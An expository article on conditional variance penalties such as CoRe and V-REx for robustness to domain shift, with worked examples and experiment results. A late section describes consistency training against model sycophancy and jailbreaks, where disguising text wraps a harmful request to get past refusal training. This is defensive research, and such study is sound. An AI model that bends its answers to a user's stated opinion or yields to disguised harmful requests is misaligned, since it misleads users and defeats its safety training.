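# Conditional variance penalties and robustness to domain shift

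## Domain shift and the three variances a penalty can target

A conditional variance penalty is a term added to the objective that a machine-learning model is trained to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The penalty grows when the loss, or the prediction itself, varies across known groups of the training data or among the members of one group. Researchers proposed such penalties to make models more robust to domain shift, a change in the data between training and use that can make a model that looked accurate perform badly.

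Domain shift can greatly increase a classifier's error. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) trained an eyeglasses detector on celebrity photographs. The pictures with glasses had slightly lower image quality, a difference people barely see. The detector erred on 2% of new pictures of the same kind, but on 65% when the link between quality and glasses was reversed, compared with 50% for random guessing.

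### Environments, risk and kinds of shift

An environment is a source of data with its own probability distribution P_e(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y: one hospital, say, or one camera. (Many papers write "domain".) The risk of a model f in environment e is its expected loss there,

R_e(f) = E_e[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. Nobody knows the distribution itself, so in practice the average loss over a sample stands in for the risk.

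Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the examples from all environments and minimises their average loss. An environment with ten times as many examples counts ten times as much, and the objective ignores which environment each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, attribute part of the problem to shuffling data. The images in MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, came from different writers under different conditions. Its makers mixed the writers so that the training and test images would be similar, which discarded information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

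Ideally, one would minimise the largest R_e(f) over every environment that might occur, including those with no training data. This maximum cannot be minimised directly, so each method below replaces it with something measurable and makes an assumption about how the unseen environments resemble the seen ones.

A joint distribution factors into P(X), the distribution of inputs, and P(Y | X), the distribution of labels given an input. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a new hospital may have older patients, but the same scan still indicates the same diagnosis. Under correlation shift, the relation between some feature and the label changes, as it did between image quality and glasses.

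A covariate shift of the whole input can include a correlation shift in one feature. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label varies widely from one environment to another, although P(Y | X) is the same in all of them. The link comes entirely from the rule that selects images for each environment. When P(Y | X) is constant, ordinary training could learn it, given a flexible enough model and enough data in every region of the inputs. If P(Y | X) changes between environments, the pooled average may be wrong for all of them.

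A spurious feature predicts the label in training through a relation that need not hold elsewhere. For example, a classifier of cows and camels may be trained on photographs that show most cows on grass and most camels in deserts. It can get low training error by labelling green pictures as cows, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that the pictures come from two countries, with 80% of cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs in strength, while a cow is recognisable by its shape in either. Pooling the pictures hides this difference. An invariant predictor relies only on relations to the label that hold in every environment considered. If 80% of cows stood on grass in both countries, comparing the two would not show that the link to grass is spurious.

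Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen divide the features of an image into core and style features. Core features have the same distribution, given the label, in every environment. The distribution of style features, such as brightness, position, posture or image quality, can differ between environments. A style feature becomes spurious when it happens to be associated with the label in the training data. They acknowledge that the division isn't always obvious. For example, grey might be an integral part of being an elephant, or it might be a property one could change and still have an elephant.

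### Worst groups and invariant predictors

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest average loss of any training group, rather than the average loss over all the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use it to train neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The assumption is that future data will be some mixture of the training groups. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the highest group risk. For example, if two groups have risks 0.2 and 0.6, a mixture with share q of the second has risk 0.2 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, when all the data come from the second group. A low worst-group risk therefore guarantees a low risk on every mixture.

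Groups here usually combine a label with an attribute suspected of being spurious. In the Waterbirds data, photographs of water birds and land birds have water or land backgrounds, which makes four groups. The smallest, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. Misclassifying all 56 adds little to the average loss that ordinary training minimizes, whereas group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group. Group DRO needs to know the group of each training example but not of test examples.

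Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training environments. Suppose that a spurious feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. Mixtures of the two cover agreement rates from 80% to 90%, so the guarantee does not extend to an environment where the rate is 10%. Arjovsky and colleagues make the criticism more formal. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model that minimises the worst environment's risk is also a stationary point (a place where the gradient vanishes) of some weighted average of the environment risks. In that sense group DRO is ordinary training with a particular choice of weights, and if every weighting favours the spurious feature, group DRO will too.

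Invariant causal prediction, a method from statistics, instead tries to identify which variables cause the outcome. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the observation that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same when something interferes with any variable other than the outcome. For every subset of the measured variables, their procedure tests whether the outcome, given that subset, behaves the same way in all environments. It then keeps only the variables common to all the subsets that pass. In one of their examples, the activity of a yeast gene called YMR321C varied more in experiments that knocked out other genes than in undisturbed cells, so the empty subset failed the test. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. If the tests are valid at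 level α, the probability that the procedure returns any variable that is not a cause is at most α. It is cautious by design, and with a single environment it returns nothing. Twenty variables already have more than a million subsets to test, so the search quickly becomes large. The method is also hard to apply to images, where the variables would be pixels and no pixel causes the label in any useful sense.

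With invariant risk minimisation (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues try to extend the idea to neural networks. IRM learns a representation, a transformation Φ of the input, such that the same classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment, instead of selecting variables. In a small example of theirs, X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1, where σ² varies between environments. X₁ is therefore a cause of Y and X₂ an effect. The best linear prediction from both puts weight 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. The regression on X₁ alone has weight 1 for every σ². It is the only regression on these variables whose coefficients stay fixed, though it predicts worse in each training environment than the regressions that use X₂.

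Finding such a Φ exactly requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, so IRMv1, the version used in practice, uses a penalty instead. It multiplies the model's output by a dummy number fixed at 1.0 and penalises the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to that number. A zero gradient means that slightly scaling the outputs up or down would not lower the risk in that environment. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, still defends the principle in *Against All Likelihood* but concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited.

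### Splitting the variance

The penalties at issue here ask for less than IRM does. They need no representation and no inner optimisation, only some losses and a variance. Which variance is the whole question, and the law of total variance sorts out the answers. For examples that fall into groups,

Var(loss) = E[Var(loss | group)] + Var(E[loss | group]).

The terms on the right are the within-group variance, the average spread of losses inside a group, and the between-group variance, the spread of the groups' average losses.

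Suppose four examples fall into two groups, with losses (0.1, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7). Each loss is 0.1 from its group mean, so the within-group variance is 0.01. The group means, 0.2 and 0.6, are each 0.2 from the overall mean of 0.4, so the between-group variance is 0.04. The total variance of the four losses is 0.05, the sum of the two.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's conditional variance regularisation (CoRe) has two versions. The first adds λ times the within-group variance of the loss, or its standard deviation, to the average loss. The second uses the variance or standard deviation of the model's prediction instead. Every example in a CoRe group has the same label, so in a two-class problem with the usual logistic loss, predictions within a group are equal exactly when the losses are equal. Both penalties are therefore zero under the same condition, but they differ in how strongly they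 penalise departures from it.

Variance risk extrapolation, or V-REx, charges for the between-group variance. The groups are environments, their average losses are the risks R_1, …, R_m, and the objective is

average of the R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m).

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced this penalty, uses the sum of the risks where this formula uses the average. The two forms have the same solutions when β in this formula equals the paper's β divided by the number of environments.

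An older line of work penalises the total variance of the loss and ignores groups. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, add a multiple of √(V/n) to the average loss, where V is the variance of the loss over all n examples. Their aim is to generalise from a finite sample, not to handle changing environments. If two models have the same average training loss, the sample gives a more precise estimate of the true risk for the one whose losses vary less, so that model is the safer choice. The penalised loss is hard to minimise directly because it is generally not convex, so an optimiser can get stuck in a local minimum. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, replace it with the worst average loss over slight reweightings of the sample, which is convex whenever the loss is and has nearly the same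 value.

In both, the penalty shrinks as data accumulate. The four losses above have a standard deviation of about 0.22; with that spread and 10,000 examples, √(V/n) is about 0.002. This shrinkage is appropriate for sampling error, which more data reduces. More photographs from the same two countries do not address the shift to cows on beaches, so λ and β are not designed to shrink with n.

The same losses can have very different between-group and within-group variances depending on how they are grouped. If the four losses are regrouped as (0.3, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.7), the total variance is still 0.05, but both groups now average 0.4, so the between-group variance is zero and the within-group variance is 0.05. A V-REx penalty on these groups would be zero, and a CoRe penalty would be five times as large as under the original grouping. With losses of (0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6), all of the variance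 is between groups. The CoRe penalty would be zero, and would stay zero if both losses in the second group rose equally.

CoRe and V-REx group the data differently, so using both does not amount to the total-variance penalty. A CoRe group is a set of pictures of one object with one label, such as several photographs of the same person wearing glasses. In Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's model, label and identity together fix the core features, so any spread within the group comes from style, and the ideal spread is zero. A V-REx group is a whole environment of different objects, some harder than others, so individual losses within it should vary and only their average is informative. A relation that holds in every environment should produce the same average error in each, provided that the environments are equally hard.

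The two methods therefore need different data. CoRe needs labels showing which pictures are of the same thing, for at least a small fraction of the data, but no environment labels, while V-REx needs the environment of every training example but no identities. Their weighting also differs from that in the law of total variance. The law weights each group by its share of the examples, while V-REx weights every environment equally and CoRe's basic estimator weights every group equally, including single pictures without a partner, whose variance is zero. The penalties match the law exactly when groups are the same size and are a good approximation otherwise.

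### Colored MNIST

Much of the debate over these penalties centres on an artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST. They give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flip a random 25% of these labels to produce the labels the model has to predict. Finally, they colour each image red or green so that the colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

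The label noise makes the task difficult because it limits any predictor that uses shape alone to 75% accuracy in every environment. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, and minimizing training error would favour using shape. Because of the noise, colour is the better predictor in training, where it is right 85% of the time if the two environments are of equal size. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule on the pooled training data is to always follow colour. That rule is right 10% of the time in the test environment, and the network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored well below chance there.

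*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) strips the images away and keeps two bits, one for the shape class and one for the colour. With so little left, the objectives can be compared by hand. Use the error rate as the loss. The colour rule has risks 0.20 and 0.10, and the shape rule has 0.25 and 0.25. Ordinary training compares averages, 0.15 against 0.25, and picks colour. Group DRO compares the worst environments, 0.20 against 0.25, and picks colour too. For V-REx the colour rule costs 0.15 + 0.0025β and the shape rule costs 0.25, so V-REx picks shape once β exceeds 40. (Real training uses a smooth loss, which moves the threshold.)

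Every handwritten digit here appears once, in one colour, so no two pictures share an identity. By Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's definition, the CoRe penalty is then zero and the method reduces to ordinary training. To have an effect, CoRe would need the same handwritten digit in both red and green.

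## The case for penalising variation among images of the same object

Two photographs of the same person wearing glasses can differ in light, posture, background and file compression. If a glasses detector gives them different scores, something other than the person or the presence of glasses caused the difference. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen build CoRe on this observation. Training can penalise the difference between the two scores even if nobody knows what caused it or which environment either photograph came from.

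### A causal model of an image

Their model describes how an image comes about:

- label: Y ← k_y(D, ε_Y)
- identity: ID ← k_id(Y, ε_ID)
- core features: core ← k_core(Y, ID)
- style features: style ← k_style(Y, ID, ε_style) + Δ
- image: X ← k_x(core, style)

Each k is a fixed function and each ε is random noise. D is the unrecorded environment. It affects how common each label is and can shift the style features by an amount Δ. ID identifies the object in the picture, such as a particular person, and may be missing for most images.

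The arrows run from label to image: the animal is an elephant, and so the picture shows a trunk. Invariant causal prediction looks for causes of the label, whereas the aim here is to rely on those effects of the label that stay the same everywhere. (If a person looks at an existing picture and attaches a label to it, the arrow between image and label points the other way. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen have in mind the case where someone sets out to photograph an elephant.)

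The equation for the core features contains neither noise nor Δ, so any variation within a group must come from style. Real photographs only approximate this. If someone wears reading glasses in one picture and sunglasses in another, the glasses themselves have changed, and the penalty treats that change as style too.

We measure a style shift relative to the natural variation of style within a group. If brightness has a standard deviation of 10 units among pictures of one person, an environment that brightens every picture by 20 units shifts style by two standard deviations, which requires a budget of 2² = 4. The worst-case loss L_ξ(θ) is the largest expected loss of a model with parameters θ under any shift within a budget ξ, and L_∞(θ) is its limit as ξ grows without bound.

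### The estimator and its four variants

CoRe chooses θ to minimise

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i, f_θ(x_i)) + λ · (1/m) Σ_j (1/|G_j|) Σ_{i in G_j} (f_θ(x_i) − μ_j)²,

where G_1, …, G_m are the groups of images with the same label and identity, and μ_j is the model's mean output in group j. For a classifier, f_θ(x) is the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If two photographs of one person get logits of 1 and 3, their mean is 2 and the variance of the group is 1. For a pair, the variance is always a quarter of the squared difference.

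This is the variance of the prediction. The other three variants use the loss instead of the prediction, the standard deviation instead of the variance, or both. The standard deviation penalises small discrepancies more heavily, because halving the gap between two logits halves the standard deviation but cuts the variance to a quarter. In practice the choice mattered little. On a small glasses-detection task, the error was 18.1% with ordinary training and between 15.1% and 15.6% with the four variants, with no statistically significant differences among the variants. Most of the experiments therefore use the variance of the logit.

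An image without a partner forms a group of one and adds nothing to the penalty. One experiment below has 50 pairs among 20,000 images. Even a variance of 1 in every pair would raise the average over groups by only 0.0025, so λ has to be large for the pairs to have any effect.

### Unlimited shifts in style

Theorem 1 covers logistic regression when style enters the image linearly, as X = k_x(core) + W · style, where the matrix W turns q style features into pixels. A shift δ in style then changes the logit by δ · (Wᵀθ). If Wᵀθ is zero, the shift has no effect. Otherwise, a large enough shift pushes some images arbitrarily far to the wrong side of the boundary, and the logistic loss grows without limit. L_∞(θ) is therefore infinite for every model that puts any weight on style.

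With probability 1, ordinary training produces a model that depends on style. It would avoid this only if the training loss were exactly flat in every style direction at the best model that ignores style. That has probability zero because the style of the training images is random with a continuous distribution.

With infinite λ, CoRe permits only models that give equal logits within each group. Two images in a group share their core features, so they differ only by W times the difference in their styles, and equal logits require θ to ignore that difference. Suppose style consists of brightness and sharpness. A pair that differs only in brightness forces the weight on brightness to zero and leaves the weight on sharpness free. A second pair that differs in sharpness forces the weight on sharpness to zero as well. Once the pairs span all q directions, CoRe becomes ordinary training restricted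 to models that ignore style, and as the sample grows, its worst-case loss approaches the lowest any model can reach.

The proof assumes that style varies in every direction around its usual value, that W has full rank, and that the number of grouped examples is at least q with probability tending to one. The linearity of style matters most, because it means that equal outputs within a few pairs imply equal outputs for every possible style. A deep network can give equal outputs within every training pair and still respond to styles between or beyond those in the pairs.

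The infinite loss of ordinary training is also less alarming than it sounds. It comes from applying an unlimited shift to an unbounded loss, so a model with a tiny weight on style has the same infinite loss as one that relies only on style. CoRe also has infinite loss when it penalises the variance of the logit with a finite λ. A squared penalty is flat at zero, so it can shrink the weight on style but not eliminate it.

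### Small shifts in style

Theorem 2 concerns the finite case and gives λ a meaning. It drops the linear model and holds for general losses:

L_ξ(θ) = E[ℓ] + √ξ · SD(θ) + O(max{ξ, ζ}),

where SD(θ) is the average standard deviation of the loss within groups and ζ is a cap on how much style varies within a group. The first two terms are CoRe's objective, in the standard-deviation-of-loss variant, with λ = √ξ.

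A small shift δ changes the expected loss by about ∇h · δ, where ∇h is the slope of the loss with respect to style. The worst shift within the budget changes it by √ξ · √(∇hᵀ Σ ∇h), where Σ is the covariance of style within the group. The second factor is, to first order, the standard deviation of the loss within the group, which can be computed from the training data without knowing what the style features are. The worst-case change is proportional to this standard deviation because shifts are measured in units of natural variation.

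λ is roughly the size of the style shift to guard against, measured in standard deviations. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 within groups, λ = 2 corresponds to a shift of up to two standard deviations, which would raise the expected loss by at most about 0.2. An unconditional variance penalty has a similar worst-case interpretation, but for shifts of the whole distribution rather than of style alone.

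Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that larger shifts bring in higher-order terms, and that the result is for the full population, so a finite sample needs further conditions. The printed error term is also loose. SD(θ) is at most of order √ζ, so the correction is at most of order √(ξζ), which never exceeds the larger of ξ and ζ. The theorem as stated therefore allows an error as large as the correction. Its assumptions seem to support a tighter bound, of order √ξ · ζ + ξ · ζ, under which the correction dominates when style varies little within groups.

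Nobody knows ξ in advance, so the paper recommends raising λ until the validation loss starts to increase considerably. This limits the loss of accuracy but doesn't set the degree of protection in advance.

### Experiments on familiar and flipped data

In each of the main experiments, a style feature is correlated with the label in the training data. One test set keeps that correlation and a second reverses it. The same network is trained with and without the CoRe penalty, both times with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The table gives the percentage of errors, averaged over five runs. The last column, calculated from the others, considers a mixture of the two test sets. It gives the share of data from the reversed set above which CoRe makes fewer errors overall.

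| Task (style feature) | Familiar data: ordinary → CoRe | Flipped data: ordinary → CoRe | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (glasses) | 2.0 → 5.9 | 38.5 → 24.1 | 21% |
| Gender, pretrained features | 5.5 → 5.9 | 30.3 → 21.7 | 4% |
| Glasses (image quality) | 2 → 13 | 65 → 28 | 23% |
| Child or adult stick figure (movement) | 3 → 4 | 41 → 9 | 3% |
| Horse or elephant (colour) | 24 → 30 | 52 → 30 | 21% |

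The gender task uses 16,982 photographs of celebrities, chosen so that the men mostly wear glasses and the women mostly don't. In the flipped set, every woman wears glasses and no man does. Only 500 of the training images count as grouped with another picture of the same person, and the results depend on who those 500 images show. When they all showed men, CoRe reduced the error on flipped data from 49.4% to 35.7% but raised the error on familiar data from 1.9% to 10.1%.

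A classifier can rely on glasses even when it has better features than a small network learns. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen fitted a logistic regression to the features of Inception V3, a much larger network already trained on other images. The regression's error on flipped data was lower than the small network's but still 30.3%. CoRe cut this to 21.7% while raising the error on familiar data by only 0.3 points.

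Two controls on the same task show how much the penalty's benefit depends on grouping images of the same person. One penalised variance among all pictures with the same label, and the other penalised variance among all pictures. Neither did better than ordinary training on the flipped set. This makes sense, since pictures of different women differ in core features as well as style, so penalising all of that variation discourages the model from using either. In a related experiment with brightness as the style feature, pairing images of different people with the same label made CoRe's advantage over ordinary training much smaller.

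In the image-quality task, pictures with glasses are more heavily compressed. The training set has 20,000 pictures, and the penalty acts on groups of pictures of the same person wearing glasses, 5,000 grouped examples in all. CoRe's error on the flipped set is 28%, far below the 65% without the penalty but still poor. Replacing the groups with controlled pairs, each made of a picture and a recompressed copy, brought the error down to 13%. Compression is the only difference within a controlled pair, whereas two natural photographs of a person differ in many ways at once, so compression is a small part of the variation that the penalty reduces.

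The penalty can work with few pairs of images. In the stick-figure experiment, the children in the training data moved vigorously and the adults stood still, though height was the reliable sign of age. With 50 pairs, each showing one figure in two slightly different poses, the error on dancing adults and still children fell from 41% to 9%. Results varied a lot from run to run with 20 pairs, and were about the same with 500 or 2,000 pairs as with 50.

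In the elephant task, the researchers added greyscale copies of 250 elephant pictures, which brought the training set to 1,850 images of elephants and horses. Elephants are nearly grey already, so each copy barely differs from its original. Even so, CoRe's error was about 30% both on ordinary pictures and on a set with grey horses and reddish-brown elephants, where ordinary training did no better than guessing. A model that ignores colour should have similar error on both sets, but it also loses the help that colour gives on ordinary pictures, where ordinary training had an error of 24%.

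That loss on familiar data appears throughout the table, and it follows from the method. Style features predict the label as long as the old association holds, and a model that can't use them loses that benefit. Whether CoRe is worth using therefore depends on the data it will face. If that data resembles the training data, CoRe does worse. In an equal mixture of the two gender test sets, glasses carry roughly no information about gender, but CoRe already does better when only about one picture in five comes from the flipped set.

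In one experiment without a constructed shift, the researchers trained glasses detectors on five sets of about 290 pictures, with only ten people in each set, and tested them on other people. Sets this small will contain misleading patterns by chance. For example, the people with glasses may happen to be outdoors more often. CoRe lowered the error for all five sets, by between 9% and 29% of its original value. These gains are smaller than those on flipped data, where the researchers built the shifts to be as damaging as possible.

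The penalty can also serve as a diagnostic. On the test images of the first small dataset, it was 18.9 for the ordinary model and 0.7 for the CoRe model. A gap this large suggests that the ordinary model depends on style. Computing the penalty requires only the groups of images that show the same object.

### Is this just data augmentation?

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or recoloured ones, so that the model learns to ignore the alteration. When CoRe's groups come from augmentation, a sceptic can accurately describe it as augmentation plus a term that penalises differences between the model's predictions for an image and its copies. The question is then whether that term improves on simply pooling the copies with the rest of the data.

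Penalising variation between images of the same digit reduced errors on rotated digits. The training set had 10,000 upright MNIST digits and copies of 200 of them rotated by 35 to 70 degrees. A network trained on the pooled images misclassified 22% of rotated test digits. With the CoRe penalty, which linked each copy to its original, the error was 10%. Pooling needs many more rotated copies to reach the same accuracy.

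Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* that, for linear regression, consistency regularisation needs less data than ordinary training on the augmented set. Consistency regularisation penalises differences between the outputs for an example and its augmented copy. They extend the analysis to augmentations that wrongly change the label, and confirm the advantage on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, with no other changes to the model or data. In the linear case, ordinary training uses the augmented copies as extra data to estimate every coefficient, including those that should be zero. A consistency constraint sets the coefficients along the augmented directions to zero directly, which leaves fewer to estimate.

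The image-quality task supports a second, weaker reply. Adding the recompressed copies to the pooled data barely changed the ordinary model's error. But all the copies were of pictures with glasses, at the same low quality, so the added data kept the misleading association between glasses and low quality. Someone using augmentation competently would also degrade the pictures without glasses, and that would probably have helped.

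It would also require knowing that image quality was the problem. CoRe's natural groups don't require this, because pictures of the same person vary in many ways and the penalty acts on all of that variation. The drawback is the gap between 28% and 13%.

### Adversarial logit pairing

The same penalty was also used in computer security, where it ran into more trouble. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates such examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, add λ times the squared difference between the logits of each image and its altered version. They argue that the label alone doesn't show the model that an altered image is closer to its original than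 to any other image of the same class. Apart from a constant factor, this is CoRe's variance-of-prediction penalty with pairs as groups, as Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also credit Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen with proposing a similar term first.

Kannan and colleagues reported that pairing raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes, from 3.9% with adversarial training to 27.9%. These figures were for an attacker with full access to the model who could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. Their attacks searched for a damaging change in at most 10 steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the search for up to 1,000 steps on the released model, and its accuracy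 fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

Mosbach and colleagues then tested the method on three sets of images with stronger attacks, restarting the search many times from random points. They found gains, but small ones:

- On MNIST, adding pairing to adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9%. With a different mix of training examples it lowered accuracy, from 88.0% to 85.7%.
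- On CIFAR-10, another set of small images, the best paired model kept 10.7% accuracy under attack, against 7.3% for the best adversarially trained one. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.5%, against 73.8%, and a plain network had 83.0%.
- On Tiny ImageNet, pairing improved the best adversarially trained model by 0.2 points and cost 4.2 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

A variant that paired random images, usually of different classes, and pulled their logits together had 62.4% accuracy on MNIST under the usual attack but only 4.1% under the strongest. The usual attack overstated its robustness because pulling the logits together had made the loss surface bumpy, so a search that followed the slope got stuck before finding a damaging alteration.

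This problem does not affect CoRe's own experiments, which test on fixed sets of shifted images and involve no search. The failure on ImageNet does matter for its theory, however. An attacker sees the model and then chooses from an enormous number of possible alterations, whereas training equalises the logits only for the few alterations it generated. In the linear model of Theorem 1, equalising the logits for a few pairs equalises them for all the others, but this evidently did not happen in the deep network.

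### Newer work on paired examples

In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) created 256 of the image pairs that CoRe needs for Colored MNIST, each showing one digit in both colours. They kept the image features of CLIP, a large pretrained network, fixed and trained only a linear classifier. On test data with the colours reversed, ordinary training reached 17.0% accuracy. A CoRe-type penalty on the squared difference in logits between paired images raised this to 57.2%, well short of the 75% that shape alone allows. On Waterbirds, with 240 pairs showing the same bird on land and on water, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 52.7% to 66.8%. Group DRO reached 79.8% without pairs, but it used the group label of every training image.

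They also analyse what happens when pairs are imperfect, so that the two members differ a little in ways that matter to the label. Suppose the features of each pair differ by a true style difference plus random noise of variance σ² in every direction. The penalty then presses on all the classifier's weights, useful ones included, in proportion to σ². Their bound on the risk in a new environment contains the terms

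λσ²‖w*‖²/2 + ρ²/(8λ(g + σ²)),

where w* is the best classifier that ignores style, ρ is the size of the coming shift, and g is the amount of variation the pairs contain in the style direction they cover worst. The first term is the damage to useful features, which grows with λ. The second is the remaining exposure to style, which shrinks with λ. With perfect pairs, σ = 0, the first term vanishes and λ can rise without limit, as in Theorem 1. With noise there is a best finite value. If ρ, g and ‖w*‖ are all 1, noise of σ = 0.1 puts it near λ = 5, where the two terms add up to about 0.05. At σ = 0.5 it falls to about 0.9 and the sum rises to about 0.22. (A further term, for random fluctuation among the pairs, shrinks as they accumulate.)

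Bai and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids part of this drawback. They find the few directions in which paired images differ most, remove them from the features, and then train as usual. This gave 67.9% on the coloured digits and 70.1% on the birds, better than the penalty on both. In a test where the researchers could set the number of pairs and the amount of noise, the penalty was competitive when there were few pairs.

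Pairs protect mainly against the variation they contain, as expected from the brightness-and-sharpness example, and collecting them for one known problem can make an unknown one worse. In the UrbanCars image dataset, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. With 256 pairs that varied only the background, the penalty raised accuracy under a changed background from 45.4% to 85.7%. Under a changed object, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%, presumably because the classifier relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background. An even mixture of both kinds of pair gave 68.3% accuracy on the worst group, against 52.9% with background pairs alone and 42.6% with object pairs alone.

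The quality of pairs also limits *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025), which alternates two training steps instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The first step reduces the differences between paired images in how each feature contributes to the prediction. The second reduces the ordinary loss, with a smaller step while those differences remain. On Waterbirds with a perfect association between bird and background, 124 pairs raised accuracy on the worst group from 37.9% to 86.3%. Group DRO cannot upweight water birds on land if the training data contain none, so the pairs add information here that no reweighting could provide.

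Clean pairs of bird images were easy to make by pasting a bird onto another background. For celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender, so the researchers used an image-editing model to change the gender and keep the hair. The edits left artefacts and often changed more than gender. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, while group DRO reached 88.9%. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%, and CoRe similarly lowers accuracy on familiar data.

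### Paired prompts for language models

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) have since applied the idea to language models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, which treats both failures as problems of consistency. A sycophantic model changes its answer to suit an opinion the user has mentioned, and a jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text meant to get past the model's training to refuse. In both cases an irrelevant part of the prompt changes the answer, much as image quality changed the verdict on glasses. They trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt containing the irrelevant cue as it does to the same prompt without the cue, either by matching its written answers or by matching its internal activations. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well, but matching the answers worked better against jailbreaks.

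*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the same approach to 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version, and uses 100 others for testing. The model's own refusal of the direct request is the target for its answer to the disguised one. CoRe's symmetric penalty instead pulls both outputs towards their mean and relies on the ordinary loss, with its known labels, to keep that mean correct. A symmetric penalty would be zero if the model complied with both versions of a harmful request, so without labels, someone has to decide which answer in the pair is right.

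## The case for equalising loss across environments

Most datasets lack repeated pictures of one object, which CoRe needs, but many record where each example came from, such as the hospital, camera or year, and that is enough for V-REx. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021), which introduced V-REx, assumes that future data will differ from the training data in the same ways as the training environments differ from one another, though possibly by more. Suppose a diagnostic model has a risk of 0.10 at one hospital and 0.15 at another with older scanners. Its risk will probably be even higher at a third hospital with the oldest scanners. If the risk were 0.15 at both of the first two hospitals, scanner age would seem not to matter, and the third hospital would be less of a worry.

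### The risk plane

A model's risk in an environment is the sum, over all possible examples, of each example's probability times the model's loss on it. The loss on a given example is the same in every environment, so the risk is a linear function of the probabilities. Two environments therefore define a straight line of distributions, along which the risk changes at a constant rate. Three environments define a plane. Krueger and colleagues call this surface the "risk plane" for any number of environments, and they aim to flatten it.

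In Colored MNIST the slope matters a great deal. The training environments differ only in how often colour agrees with the label, 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The test environment, at 10%, lies on the same line, seven further steps of ten percentage points. For any model and any loss,

R_test = R_80 + 7 · (R_80 − R_90).

A model that predicts from colour has error rates of 0.20 and 0.10 in training, so its test error is 0.20 + 7 × 0.10 = 0.90. A model with error rates of 0.21 and 0.19 looks almost stable, but its test error is 0.35. The test risk is guaranteed to equal the training risk only when the gap is zero.

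The formula is exact because the test environment lies on the line through the training environments. Two environments show only one direction of change, so equal risks in both would not protect against a different change, such as digits written with a thicker pen. Each further environment adds at most one direction.

The effect of equal risks also depends on the kind of shift that the environments display. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with an input that takes only the values 0, 1 and 2. With some numbers filled in, their example has three environments:

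- In environment A, 60% of the examples with input 2 have label 1.
- Environment B is the same, except that the figure is 80%.
- Environment C is the same as A, except that input 0 is twice as common and input 1 correspondingly rarer.

The risks in A and B can be equal only if the model has the same loss for both labels at input 2, so it must give each a probability of 50%. Ordinary training would give label 1 its pooled frequency, about 67%. The risks in A and C can be equal only if the average losses at inputs 0 and 1 are equal, so a model of limited capacity has to fit both inputs equally well. A and B differ in the relation between input and label, while A and C differ by a covariate shift. IRM would also predict 50% at input 2, but it would divide the model's capacity among the inputs according to how common they are.

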